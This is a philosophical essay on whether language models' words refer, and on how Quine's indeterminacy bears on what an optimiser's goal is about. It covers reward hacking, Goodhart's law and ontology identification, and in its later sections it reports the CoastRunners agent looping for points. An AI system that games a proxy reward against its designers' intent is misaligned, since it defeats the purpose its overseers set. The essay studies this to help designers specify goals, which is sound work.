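Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), assumes that language models lack the intention Kripke requires for borrowing a name, and argues that they can borrow words anyway. Kripke's condition is meant to keep later uses of a name continuous with earlier ones, and Koch thinks an intention is just the human way of doing this. People need the intention only when they first pick up a name. Afterwards they use the name without thinking about whom they got it from, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. Training provides this continuity for a language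 model, because engineers build the model to go on using words as the writers of its training text used them. Koch notes that this is a contingent fact about today's models, since someone could train a system to depart from human usage.

Koch also suggests that a model can't do what the aardvark's owner did. That is too strong, since a user can tell a chatbot to call an aardvark Napoleon for the rest of a conversation. But Koch can reply that the chatbot has borrowed the new name from the user, since he allows for borrowing in which the reference lasts only as long as the chat.

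Koch moves from names to kind terms such as "tiger" and "gold", and then to social terms such as "money". Kripke thought kind terms spread from speaker to speaker just as names do, so if training preserves the reference of "Peano", it should preserve the reference of "rabbit" too.

Koch doesn't discuss the qua problem. He argues only that models can borrow a word's reference once people have fixed it. This is reasonable, since on the hybrid theory a borrower doesn't need the description that helped to ground the word. But the account of kind terms that he adopts already contains such a description. It says that something is water if it is the same liquid as the liquid in a certain sample. The word "liquid" specifies what sort of thing in the sample is being named, as "that animal" did for the echidna. For "rabbit", the formula would be "the same kind of animal as the animal in the sample",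 which picks out whole rabbits only if "animal" is already true of whole animals. So Koch's argument relies on people having solved the qua problem somehow.

### Green's objection and Koch's answer

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Green doubts that models apply words "in just the same way" as the people they learned from. People don't seem to learn words by placing them in a vector space according to how often they occur near one another. They can also call a beach ball red because they see that it is red, and can apologise or give a warning. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he was describing what engineers built the model to do, which it can do in a very different way from humans. A person who couldn't apologise could still refer to Peano. This seems right, since the causal theory never required people who borrow a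 word's reference to recognise what they talk about.

Green's other objection bears more on Quine's rabbit problem. A chain that leads back to a dubbing works for names and kind terms but not for quantifiers and logical words, since nobody ever introduced "every" by pointing at a sample of it. The same goes for "two" and "same", which are among the words Quine's linguist had to translate before he could choose between rabbits and rabbit-stages. So even if a model inherits the reference of "rabbit" in the way Koch describes, we still need to explain how its devices of individuation got their meanings.

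Green's own account covers all words. It uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar. Someone who speaks no Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka", aware that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, and the sentence still means that the dog barks. Language models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry the usual meanings.

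Koch replies that a phatic act requires an intention to speak the language. A cough that sounds exactly like "go" isn't the word "go", even if the person coughing knows English grammar. He also thinks Green makes reference too easy. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and a stranger happens to have that name, Koch hasn't referred to the stranger, even though he knows the grammar.

Green could answer that the made-up name isn't a word of Koch's language. But then something has to make a model's strings words of English, most obviously the fact that the model got them from English text. So Green's account seems to need a history too, though a looser one than Koch's, in which a model takes over a whole language instead of borrowing one name at a time. This looser inheritance is more useful here because it includes "same" and "two" along with "rabbit".

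### Reference from the designers

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) denies that a model joins any chain of communication. He argues that training uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where the books' subject doesn't matter.

Wheeler's evidence about how models work comes partly from asking ChatGPT, whose answers are unreliable. In another exchange that he prints, its answer was that training provides "the same causal continuity that secures reference for human speakers", which is close to Koch's view. The comparison with counting isn't convincing either, since counting occurrences of "and" doesn't enable a person to write philosophy. Wheeler also grants that the posts matter, because he says that if an exact duplicate of a trained model came into existence by accident,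 its sentences wouldn't be true.

Wheeler proposes instead that a model's words refer because of what its designers intended. A thermostat that shows 70.3 degrees displays a truth even though nobody had that temperature in mind, because its makers built it to display the temperature. Similarly, he thinks that designers built language models to give true and relevant answers, and that when the designers succeed, the answers have truth values.

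This may explain how a model's sentences can be true, but it doesn't settle what their words refer to. Every compensated reinterpretation makes the same sentences true, so a system designed to produce true sentences works equally well whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to their cosmic complements. To rule out the complements, Wheeler would have to add that the designers wanted true sentences of English, with the meanings English words already have. The model's words would then get their reference from human words after all, through the designers' intentions.

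### The objection from missing intentions

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." In fact it is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think most people would call her statement false, even though a cricket bat is stuck there. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about. They argue that nothing determines what "bat" means when a language model produces the same sentence with no intention behind it.

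They extend this to every word. Any string of letters could have meant something else, and British speakers can use "boot" for a part of a car that Canadians don't use it for. So a speaker needs attitudes that attach her words to the conventions of one language. These attitudes needn't be conscious. Sita implicitly intends to talk about the mammal if her concept of that mammal leads her to say "bat".

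Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no such attitudes because it encodes only how pieces of text go together. They base this partly on the claim that a model uses the same vector for "bat" in both senses. This is true of the vector the model starts with, but later layers revise it according to context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 finding that the language model BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. An internal state that differs between the two senses and affects what the model writes next is at least something like Sita's implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could insist that such a state is still only about text, but the example of "bat" doesn't show this.

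Even if they are right that a model's words have no reference, speakers' intentions wouldn't explain why "rabbit" refers to rabbits and not rabbit-stages. Sita's word is about bats because her concept is, but we can then ask why her concept is about bats and not bat-stages, which is the same regress that the hybrid theory faces.

Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy object from a different direction in *On the Referential Capacity of Language Models* (2024), their commentary on Mandelkern and Linzen. They are internalists, who explain meaning mainly by what goes on in speakers' minds. They accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, including names like "Peano", but warn against generalising it to the rest of language. Noam Chomsky's example of "London" shows why an internalist would be cautious. We can say that London is polluted, and also that it could burn down and be rebuilt elsewhere,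 and it's hard to find one object in the world that fits both remarks. "Rabbit" is similarly flexible, since it can mean an animal on the lawn or the meat in a stew. If "rabbit" doesn't refer to things in the world, a model has no reference to inherit, but people don't refer to rabbits with the word either.

### When a model coins a name

A model can also use a name that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first ask how much we can explain if models only pass on text. If the wind blows a page of a Shakespeare biography into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare because the original page does. They call this derivative reference. A language model's new sentences can also be derivatively meaningful. Their words come from human text, and the model is sensitive to what made that text intelligible,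 since it would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish.

New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, make up a name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, and probably no one had called him Marion Starlight before. In a second task, a model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its elements and then describe it. They expected models to manage this, and assumed so without testing it.

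Perhaps these names depend on people in some less direct way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- The people who gave feedback on the model's answers in training might supply the reference. But models without this training seem able to do the task well enough too.
- The model's creators might have intended its words to refer. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
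- The user might intend the new name to refer to whomever the clues fit. But the same prompt could come from a random generator, and "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader's understanding might be enough, as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising of the four, but a reader would also understand a sentence that the wind had written in the sand.

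A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. On interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, this counts as evidence that models have intentions. It would also weaken Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, but only for those who take interpretationism seriously.

Coining a name is a grounding, so the model is now in the same position as the traveller who names the echidna. Something has to make "Marion Starlight" the name of a man and not of his years in power. The word "person" in the prompt helps by supplying the sortal, which the model borrows from us even though it invented the name. The same would be true of the picture if it wrote "this tower is called Bim", since "tower" is also our word.

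### As determinate as our own word

If a model inherits the reference of "rabbit", its word has exactly as determinate a reference as ours. Suppose, as in the case of the two annotators, that another community's "rabbit" is true of rabbit-stages, and that its "same" differs from ours to match. Its members would write exactly what we write, so training a model on each community's texts in the same way would produce two identical models. On the inheritance view, "rabbit" would still refer to rabbits in one model and to rabbit-stages in the other. Nothing inside either model makes this difference, so if there is a fact about which unit "rabbit" applies to, the people who used the word first must have settled it.

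Green makes a modest version of this point. He wants his account to leave no more indeterminacy in a model's words than everyday language has. A model's "Aristotle", like ours, may be ambiguous between the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, but context usually makes clear which one is meant.

Someone who accepts a model as a speaker of English can say that its "rabbit" refers to rabbits, since even Quine thought this was trivial within one's own language. But a Quinean would add that accepting the model as a speaker of English already means choosing a translation manual, the one that pairs each of its words with the same word of ours. The convenience of this manual doesn't make it the only correct one.

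A word can also keep its inherited reference when its user makes many mistakes about the things it refers to. Gemini-3-Flash miscounted a single bench when the camera kept turning away from it, but a person with a bad memory can lose count of benches and still be talking about benches. So we learn rather little about what a model can pick out from knowing what its words refer to.

### Concepts with no borrowed word

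Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) discusses a system that is barely a speaker. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and the bank turns her down because a program called SmartCredit has given her a poor credit score. Suppose its output is "high risk". We naturally take this to mean that she is unlikely to repay the loan, but it isn't obvious what gives the output that meaning.

Cappelen and Dever look to the program's history to explain what its output means, because the program itself might combine thousands of details about Lucie in a way that nobody can put into words. On a version of Kripke's theory adapted to machines, "high risk" means high risk because the people who built the system, and the cases they trained it on, connected that output with risky borrowers. Even if the program relies on Lucie's postcode, its output means that she is a high risk, not that she lives in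 that postcode, and it is false if she isn't a high risk.

Cappelen and Dever call their method anthropocentric abstraction. As Koch explains it, we take a theory of reference designed for people and remove whatever is peculiar to human communication. For example, we might replace the speaker who points and names with any process that links an output to a sample. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories need less change than this.

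But the abstraction brings back the qua problem if it leaves only a sample of past borrowers to fix what SmartCredit's output means. Borrowers who defaulted have more in common than having been high risks. The bank also recorded them as defaulters, and many may have been poor. If the output borrows its meaning from the bank's phrase "high risk", the bank's staff have already chosen among these kinds. The more of this human contribution we remove, the less remains to determine which kind the output refers to.

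An image classifier falls somewhere in between. If Koch is right that design can replace intention, it could borrow reference from its annotators without intending to use "dog" as they do, because engineers build it to apply labels where annotators would. Its label "dog" would then refer to dogs if that is what the annotators meant. Likewise, the label "wolf" in the classifier trained on snowy photographs would refer to wolves, even though the network responds to snow. This is a sensible account of the word on the user's screen, but it doesn't describe what the network has learned to pick out.

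Inheritance helps even less with an internal representation that corresponds to no human word. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in a network that occurs when a text describes a small animal close to its hiding place. They can name the pattern, and the name will refer to something, but the network didn't borrow the pattern from them.

One of Koch's arguments might extend to a pattern that has no word. Koch adapts Gareth Evans's view that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. For a language model, that information could be statistics about the words that surround the name. The dominant source of a wordless pattern might well be small animals near their burrows. But Koch traces reference back to the people who wrote the texts, and they had no word for this pattern. Also, if small animals are the source of the information, their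 stages are too, so identifying the source doesn't settle which of the two the pattern refers to.

Learned goals raise the same difficulty. A robot might receive a reward whenever a camera program reports a rabbit in a hutch. Its engineers call the quantity it has learned to increase "rabbits in the hutch", but the robot learned from a number, not from that phrase. On Wheeler's approach, the engineers' intention would determine what the goal is about, provided that the design succeeded. Without that condition, no system could learn a goal that its designers hadn't intended. For example, if the robot held a photograph of a rabbit up to the camera all day, we would have to say that it was trying and failing to get rabbits into the hutch.

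When a user gives a language model its goal in English, the words in the instruction inherit their reference from human use, so "Keep the rabbits in the hutch" is about rabbits if our word "rabbits" is. But the quantity that guides the system's actions is distinct from the word in the instruction and may be about something else.

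## When does it matter to an optimiser which candidate its goal is about?

A program that sorts photographs does the same thing whether its "rabbit" is true of rabbits or of rabbit-stages. A system that acts to get more of something might act differently in the two cases, because the best way to get more rabbits may be a bad way to get more rabbit-stages.

### A keeper with 1,200 units of feed

Suppose a keeper has 1,200 units of feed and tells a machine to produce as many gavagai as possible. The machine can raise three breeds of rabbit. Feed is counted over a rabbit's whole life, a stage is one year of that life, and a part is a one-kilogram block of rabbit. Stages don't overlap each other, and neither do parts.

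| Breed | Life | Weight | Feed per rabbit | Rabbits | Stages | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | 1 year | 1 kg | 4 units | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Long-lived | 8 years | 1 kg | 12 units | 100 | 800 | 100 |
| Large | 4 years | 8 kg | 24 units | 50 | 200 | 400 |

The short-lived breed is best if the goal is about rabbits, the long-lived breed if it is about stages, and the large breed if it is about parts. Mixing breeds never beats raising only the best one, because each breed's yield per unit of feed is constant. A keeper who wants rabbits but has a machine that counts parts gets 50 rabbits when she could have had 300.

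Rabbits, stages and parts are always present together, but their numbers can differ. Wherever there is one rabbit, there is at least one stage and at least one part, but there may be more of either. So it matters which of them the goal is about when the goal is to have "as many as possible".

Training might never have distinguished the three goals. Suppose the machine learned its goal when the keeper had only an older breed, whose rabbits all lived 4 years, weighed 2 kilograms and ate 8 units of feed. Then $n$ rabbits always came with $4n$ stages and $2n$ parts. Any plan that produced more rabbits also produced more stages and more parts, so the three goals ranked all plans alike. When the new breeds arrive, the goals rank plans differently, much as a wolf detector and a snow detector give different results on a photograph of a wolf on grass.

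An engineer can also build the wrong goal without thinking about reference. In reinforcement learning, a system receives numerical rewards, and training makes it better at collecting them. Suppose the engineer gives one point a year for each living rabbit and calls this "rewarding the number of rabbits". That description is correct for each year's reward, but a rabbit that lives eight years adds eight points to the total. The total is therefore the number of one-year rabbit stages, and the machine will raise long-lived rabbits. To reward the number of rabbits overall, the engineer could have given one point per birth.

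Engineers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ for each year of delay. If all the rabbits are born at the same time, one that lives $L$ years yields $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{L-1}$ points. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the long-lived breed yields about 570 points and the short-lived breed 300. When $\gamma$ is 0.5, the long-lived breed yields only 199, so the machine raises short-lived rabbits even though its reward counts stages.

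### When two goals can never conflict

Let $U$ and $V$ be two goals, each of which gives a number to every outcome the machine can reach. They rank all those outcomes alike exactly when

$$V = g(U) \text{ for some strictly increasing function } g.$$

With the older breed, the number of stages was four times the number of rabbits, so $g$ was multiplication by four. With the new breeds there is no such function, because switching from short-lived to long-lived rabbits lowers the number of rabbits and raises the number of stages. A new breed is enough to make the machine's goal conflict with the keeper's, even if the machine itself doesn't change.

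The condition is stricter when the machine can't be sure what its actions will lead to. Suppose one goal counts rabbits and another counts groups of rabbits, with a single rabbit counting as a group. There are $2^n - 1$ groups of $n$ rabbits, so more rabbits always means more groups. Now suppose the machine must choose between three rabbits for certain and a coin toss that gives five rabbits or none. The coin toss gives 2.5 rabbits on average, so a machine that counts rabbits takes the three. But three rabbits form 7 groups and five form 31, so the coin toss averages 15.5 groups, and a machine that counts groups takes the coin toss.

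To agree about every gamble, the two goals need to satisfy

$$V = aU + b, \text{ with } a > 0.$$

This is enough because the average of $V$ is $a$ times the average of $U$, plus $b$, so whichever gamble is better on average by one goal is also better by the other. Nothing weaker is enough, which is a standard result from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on rational choice.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a version of this for reward functions, the rules that set how much reward each step earns. More broadly, they ask how far unlimited data can pin down a reward function, and when the remaining ambiguity matters. They say the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. By that test, the ambiguity between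 rabbits and stages was harmless while the keeper had only the older breed.

Reward functions that look quite different can favour the same plans. For example, the engineer could pay for all eight years of a long-lived rabbit's life at its birth, after discounting. This is a case of potential shaping, which adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$ can be the discounted points that the living rabbits have still to earn. Over a whole plan the additions cancel, except for $-\Phi$ at the starting state, which is the same for every plan. So paying at birth doesn't by itself make a reward about rabbits. What matters is whether a rabbit that will live longer earns more.

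Agreement in training can guarantee very little elsewhere. Suppose that breeding during training gave a white or a brown rabbit with equal probability. One point for either colour has the same average as two points for brown and none for white, and some learning methods respond only to the average. Take the machine somewhere with only white rabbits, and the first reward pays one point for each while the second pays nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned by such a method could have any average at all for an action whose effects are different in the new environment. (This depends on letting the reward vary with the state that an action leads to, as it does with the colour of the rabbit.)

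A weaker requirement is that no change of policy (a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random) raises the score on one goal while lowering it on the other. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if such a change exists. In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally. Rewarding it for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on that reward but lower on the true one. Rewarding it for the attic alone isn't safe, because it would then prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

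Even the first reward is safe only if the robot makes a definite choice of rooms. Once random policies are available, they prove, two reward functions can avoid all conflict only if they rank every policy alike or one of them is constant. The feed example helps to show why. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the engineer's yearly reward puts the three breeds in the same order as the number of rabbits does. A plan that divides the feed breaks the agreement:

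| Plan | Rabbits | Discounted yearly points |
|---|---|---|
| All short-lived | 300 | 300 |
| Half the feed to short-lived, half to large | 175 | 197 |
| All long-lived | 100 | 199 |
| All large | 50 | 94 |

The divided plan gives more rabbits than the long-lived plan but slightly fewer points. Dividing the feed here gives the same results, on average, as picking a breed at random for each unit of feed.

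This conflict is fairly harmless, since both goals still rank the short-lived plan first. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable pair doesn't guarantee hacking. Neither paper discusses rabbit-stages or undetached parts, so the application of their theorems to Quine's candidates rests on the arithmetic of the feed example.

### Goals that come out the same on every reading

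If the keeper had asked for at least one gavagai, it wouldn't have mattered which candidate the goal was about, because no plan can produce a rabbit, a rabbit-stage or an undetached rabbit part without producing the other two. The same is true of "never let the hutch be empty".

This stops working when the request is for two gavagai, because a single rabbit that lives for two years provides two one-year stages, and a single rabbit that weighs two kilograms provides two one-kilogram parts. However, a request for as many gavagai as possible at noon on a certain day distinguishes rabbits from parts but not from stages, because each living rabbit has exactly one stage at that moment.

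In the more important case, the compensated reading, the goal is about stages, but "as many as possible" counts two stages separately only if they belong to different rabbits, as in the translation Quine's linguist could give of the conversation by the path. The 800 stages of the long-lived breed then count as 100, and the 200 stages of the large breed count as 50, which are the numbers of rabbits. Both goals assign the same number to any given outcome, including outcomes nobody has thought of, so no amount of optimisation can separate them. The same is true of a proxy function, which replaces each rabbit with exactly one other object.

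So the feed example isn't an objection to Quine. If the machine raises short-lived rabbits, a translator can still say that its goal is about stages and that it counts them rabbit by rabbit. Its choice does reveal how it counts, and the keeper cares about this because the compensated stage reading gives her the 300 rabbits she wanted, while the uncompensated one gives her 100. She can leave open what the goal refers to as long as she checks how the machine counts.

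### Which stages, and which parts?

Quine could speak of rabbit-stages and undetached rabbit parts without saying how long the stages last or how big the parts are, because his argument only required some to be present whenever a rabbit was. An optimiser needs those durations and sizes specified. The results below come from counting, not from the literature.

Shortening every stage from a year to a month would multiply each total in the stages column by 12 and leave the ranking the same. The ranking does change if the machine counts every unbroken run of whole years as a stage, so that a two-year life contains two one-year stages and one two-year stage. A life of $y$ years then contains $y(y+1)/2$ stages, and the totals are 3,600 for the long-lived breed, 500 for the large breed and 300 for the short-lived breed. Long-lived rabbits are still best, but large rabbits now rank above short-lived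 ones.

Williams's stages were momentary, which is worse for an optimiser. Any rabbit has infinitely many momentary stages, and 300 rabbits have no more of them than one rabbit does. A machine that counted them would score no higher for raising a second rabbit. His pointlike parts of rabbits, the dots, have the same problem. To get a usable goal, the designer has to measure total lifetime or total volume instead of counting.

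Parts can go wrong in a more spectacular way. Suppose a rabbit has $n$ cells, and every collection of one or more of its cells counts as a part. (Someone might reject scattered collections, such as one cell from an ear with one from a foot, which would give different numbers.) The rabbit then has $2^n - 1$ parts. Compare two rabbits of $n$ cells with a single rabbit of $n + 1$ cells:

$$2\,(2^n - 1) = 2^{n+1} - 2 \;<\; 2^{n+1} - 1.$$

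The single rabbit has one more part than the pair. With $n = 3$, for instance, it has 15 parts and the pair has 14. Adding one cell to a rabbit creates more parts than adding a second rabbit of the original size, so a machine that counts parts this way should put everything into one enormous rabbit.

The same happens with the one-kilogram blocks if every collection of them counts as a part. The large breed eats 3 units of feed per kilogram. If that rate held at any size, 1,200 units would feed a single 400-kilogram rabbit with $2^{400} - 1$ parts, a number with 121 digits, while the 50 large rabbits would have 12,750 between them. Someone who said "undetached rabbit parts" to a linguist would not have expected the way parts are counted to matter, but here it changes the best plan from 50 rabbits to one.

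### Keeping one particular rabbit

Suppose the keeper wants to preserve something rather than produce more of it. She points at a rabbit called Clover and says, "Keep this gavagai in existence for as long as you can." If the goal is about the rabbit, the machine should feed Clover and keep foxes away from her. If it is about her present one-year stage, that stage ends with the year whatever the machine does, and the machine then has no reason to keep feeding her. On the compensated reading, "this gavagai still exists" means that a later stage of the same rabbit exists, so the machine still has a reason to feed her.

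If the goal is about an undetached part, such as Clover's left ear, the machine can neglect anything the ear doesn't need. When Clover gets old, the machine might do well to graft the ear onto a younger rabbit, where it would still be an undetached rabbit part but no longer part of Clover. These verdicts come from applying the definitions. A philosopher could dispute the one about grafting by arguing that an undetached part of Clover can't survive as part of anything else.

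The rabbit reading has unclear cases too, and a strong search is likely to find them. A commenter on the essay *implications of automated ontology identification* mentions a diamond that someone takes apart molecule by molecule and then reassembles, and suggests leaving such cases unresolved. That's reasonable for a system that can decline to answer. But a machine comparing plans for Clover has to evaluate the plan to take her apart every winter somehow, even if only by rejecting any plan with an unclear result.

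Being strict about what counts as preserving a thing also has a drawback. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants, as a superintelligent AI might serve humans. In one scenario, the humans treat the Ant Hill as sacred and refuse to alter it. They protect it extremely well, and are even working on moving the Earth as the sun ages. But they can't take the ants to other planets, which the ants might have liked, because a slightly different ant hill would violate their concept of the Ant Hill.

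### Why stronger search widens the gap

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A machine that counts parts for a keeper who wants rabbits shows how this can happen. Suppose it starts with the long-lived breed, which gives 100 parts and 100 rabbits, and searches for a breed that gives more parts. It first finds the short-lived breed, which gives 300 of each. If the search stopped there, the keeper would be happy. A longer search finds the large breed, which raises the parts to 400 but cuts the rabbits to 50.

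*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. It represents each policy as a point that records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later actions discounted. The points for all possible policies fill a flat-sided solid. A policy's expected total reward is a linear function of its point, so looking for the best policy means moving through the solid in the direction of increasing reward. The feed problem has the same form, except that the solid is a triangle, with one breed at each corner and the mixed plans in between.

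Each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. If two reward functions have the same direction, they rank all policies alike. If their directions are less than 90 degrees apart and the search starts inside the solid, following one reward raises the other at first. But the search eventually reaches a side and has to turn along it, and the new direction may lower the other reward. With each further turn, the reward the system is following rises more slowly, and Karwowski and colleagues show that this makes the other reward more likely to fall. The system therefore tends to run out of improvements that serve both goals before it runs out of those that serve only its own.

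In the feed problem, the angle between rabbits and parts is exactly 90 degrees. Suppose the machine starts with 400 units of feed for each breed, which gives 150 rabbits and about 267 parts. The fastest way to gain parts is to take feed from the long-lived breed and give a fifth of it to the short-lived breed and the rest to the large one. When the long-lived breed has no feed left, there are 360 parts and still 150 rabbits. The machine has now reached a side of the triangle. It can gain more parts only by taking feed from the short-lived breed, which reduces the number of rabbits from 150 to 50.

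A machine that counts stages does harm sooner, because the angle between stages and rabbits is more than 90 degrees. From the same starting point, the number of rabbits falls as soon as the machine begins to improve its plan.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens when the numbers are not hand-picked. They generated small simulated environments with randomly chosen true rewards and a range of imperfect substitutes for each. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, optimising the substitute more strongly lowered the true reward at some point. They also report that the effect is milder for systems that discount the future heavily, which fits the earlier case in which a machine rewarded for stages raised short-lived rabbits.

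That figure is evidence that the pattern is common but far from inevitable. It doesn't give the probability that a machine's unit of counting will cause trouble, because the experiments used random mismatches and the one between rabbits and parts isn't random. A machine can also do badly without causing a drop. If it counts stages, starts with long-lived rabbits and sticks with them, it never loses the keeper a rabbit, but she has 100 when she could have had 300. So the 19.3% doesn't really contradict a follow-up essay on *The Pointers Problem*, which argues from Goodhart's law that an approximate version of someone's values is almost never good enough to optimise.

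Stopping early can prevent the drop. Karwowski and colleagues can calculate when to stop if the designer knows an upper limit on the angle between the machine's reward and the true one. In their experiments this prevented every drop, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the feed problem, a designer who knew only that the angle was at most 90 degrees would stop at the side of the triangle with 150 rabbits, which is three times as many as the machine would have left her but half as many as she could have had.

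*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that ignores harmless conflicts of the kind in the table of discounted points. It starts from a reward that is correlated with the true one under some existing policy. Optimising that reward counts as hacking if it yields less of the true reward than the existing policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this standard as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. The keeper's older breed gave her 150 rabbits from 1,200 units of feed, and stages and parts were perfectly correlated with rabbits. She has 100 rabbits if the machine then optimises stages and 50 if it optimises parts, so both count as hacking.

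### When the terms of the goal drop out of the world model

In the feed example, the machine's model of the world stayed the same and only its options changed. A system that keeps learning may also replace the model in which its goal was stated. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the example of a machine built to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers might not know what diamond is ultimately made of, or they might know exactly and still be unable to find diamond in the machine's model.

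An early attempt at a solution came from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. If a goal $U$ gives scores to the states of an old model, and a function $\phi$ translates each state of the new model into states of the old one, then the machine can score a new state by translating it first:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = U(\phi(s)).$$

The hard part is choosing $\phi$. De Blanc looked for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of actions and about what the agent will see.

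De Blanc's example was an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then finds out there are five. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best translation his program found matched each end with its counterpart and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

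De Blanc's method works in the corridor example because the two ends look different. Suppose they looked the same, and the agent could only stay put or step in a random direction. A translation that swapped left and right, which is a compensated reinterpretation on a very small scale, would then predict everything equally well, so the method could not determine which end the agent's goal was about.

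Rabbits and stages cause a different difficulty, because a machine's new model may divide the world more finely than its old one. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016 thesis from the University of Tartu, treats such changes as one of several distinct problems. Suppose the old model listed rabbits, and the new one has a separate record for each year of each rabbit's life. If the translation turns every record into a rabbit, the machine will be right about whether the hutch holds a rabbit in any given year, but it will count the 100 long-lived rabbits as 800. To preserve the keeper's goal, the translation must also link the records that belong to the same rabbit.

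Nor is it enough to show that a translation exists. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation, a linear function that turns one model's description into the other's. Suppose the new model says how many rabbits of each breed there are: $s$ short-lived, $l$ long-lived and $g$ large. The totals for the three candidates are

$$\text{rabbits} = s + l + g, \qquad \text{stages} = s + 8l + 4g, \qquad \text{parts} = s + l + 8g.$$

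All three are linear, so all three translations are available, and the designer still has to choose one.

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* raises the question for human values. People care about trees and about other people's happiness, but they infer these things and never observe them directly, so the things are latent variables in a model of the world. People also care about the things themselves, not just their estimates of them, so a machine that only made strangers look happy wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted them to be happy. The pointers problem is to say what in the world, or in another system's model of it, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model.

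Sometimes the concept in a goal refers to nothing. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, but there are no ghosts, so a machine with an accurate world model has no obvious way to help. Wentworth argues that trees are easier because they share a pattern that even an alien could discover, since examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. This seems a good reason to think that "tree" has something to refer to. But tree-stages follow the same pattern, so the argument doesn't settle whether a machine whose goal is more trees should plant saplings or keep old oaks alive.

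In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) later worked out when a translation is guaranteed, citing Quine's indeterminacy as the problem behind their question. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable has to account for every connection between the observations. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, only if she can also work hers out from each observation alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. You can work it out from any large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk give you no further information about another.

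The proof starts from the fact that Bob's variable accounts for all the connections between two observations, so any information they share must pass through it. Alice's variable can be worked out from either observation, so it is shared information, and Bob's variable must determine it. If Bob's variable meets the same condition, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell add that such variables don't always exist, and that in practice the interesting ones usually meet the conditions only approximately.

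But the guarantee covers only information, which isn't enough to specify a goal. While the keeper had only the older breed, the number of stages was always four times the number of rabbits, so anyone who knew one number could work out the other. If Alice's variable is the number of rabbits and Bob's is the number of stages, they can translate perfectly between the two, but they will still disagree about what to do with 1,200 units of feed when the new breeds arrive.

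## What have trained agents done when coinciding goals came apart, and what can designers do?

Engineers have trained real agents that went wrong in a similar way to the keeper's imaginary machine. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes one that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress round the course. The engineers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, and trained the agent to increase its score. The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after being knocked over, and drove in circles there, timing each circle to hit the targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

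Suppose the boat made ten circles and hit all three targets each time, for 30 hits but only three targets. On an ordinary lap, where a boat passes each target once, the two numbers would be equal, just as the numbers of rabbits and one-year stages are equal when every rabbit lives for a year. The score would be the same even if a target that reappears counted as a new target, because the game adds points for every hit. It was clear what the reward counted, but the engineers were wrong to expect that a high score would require finishing the race.

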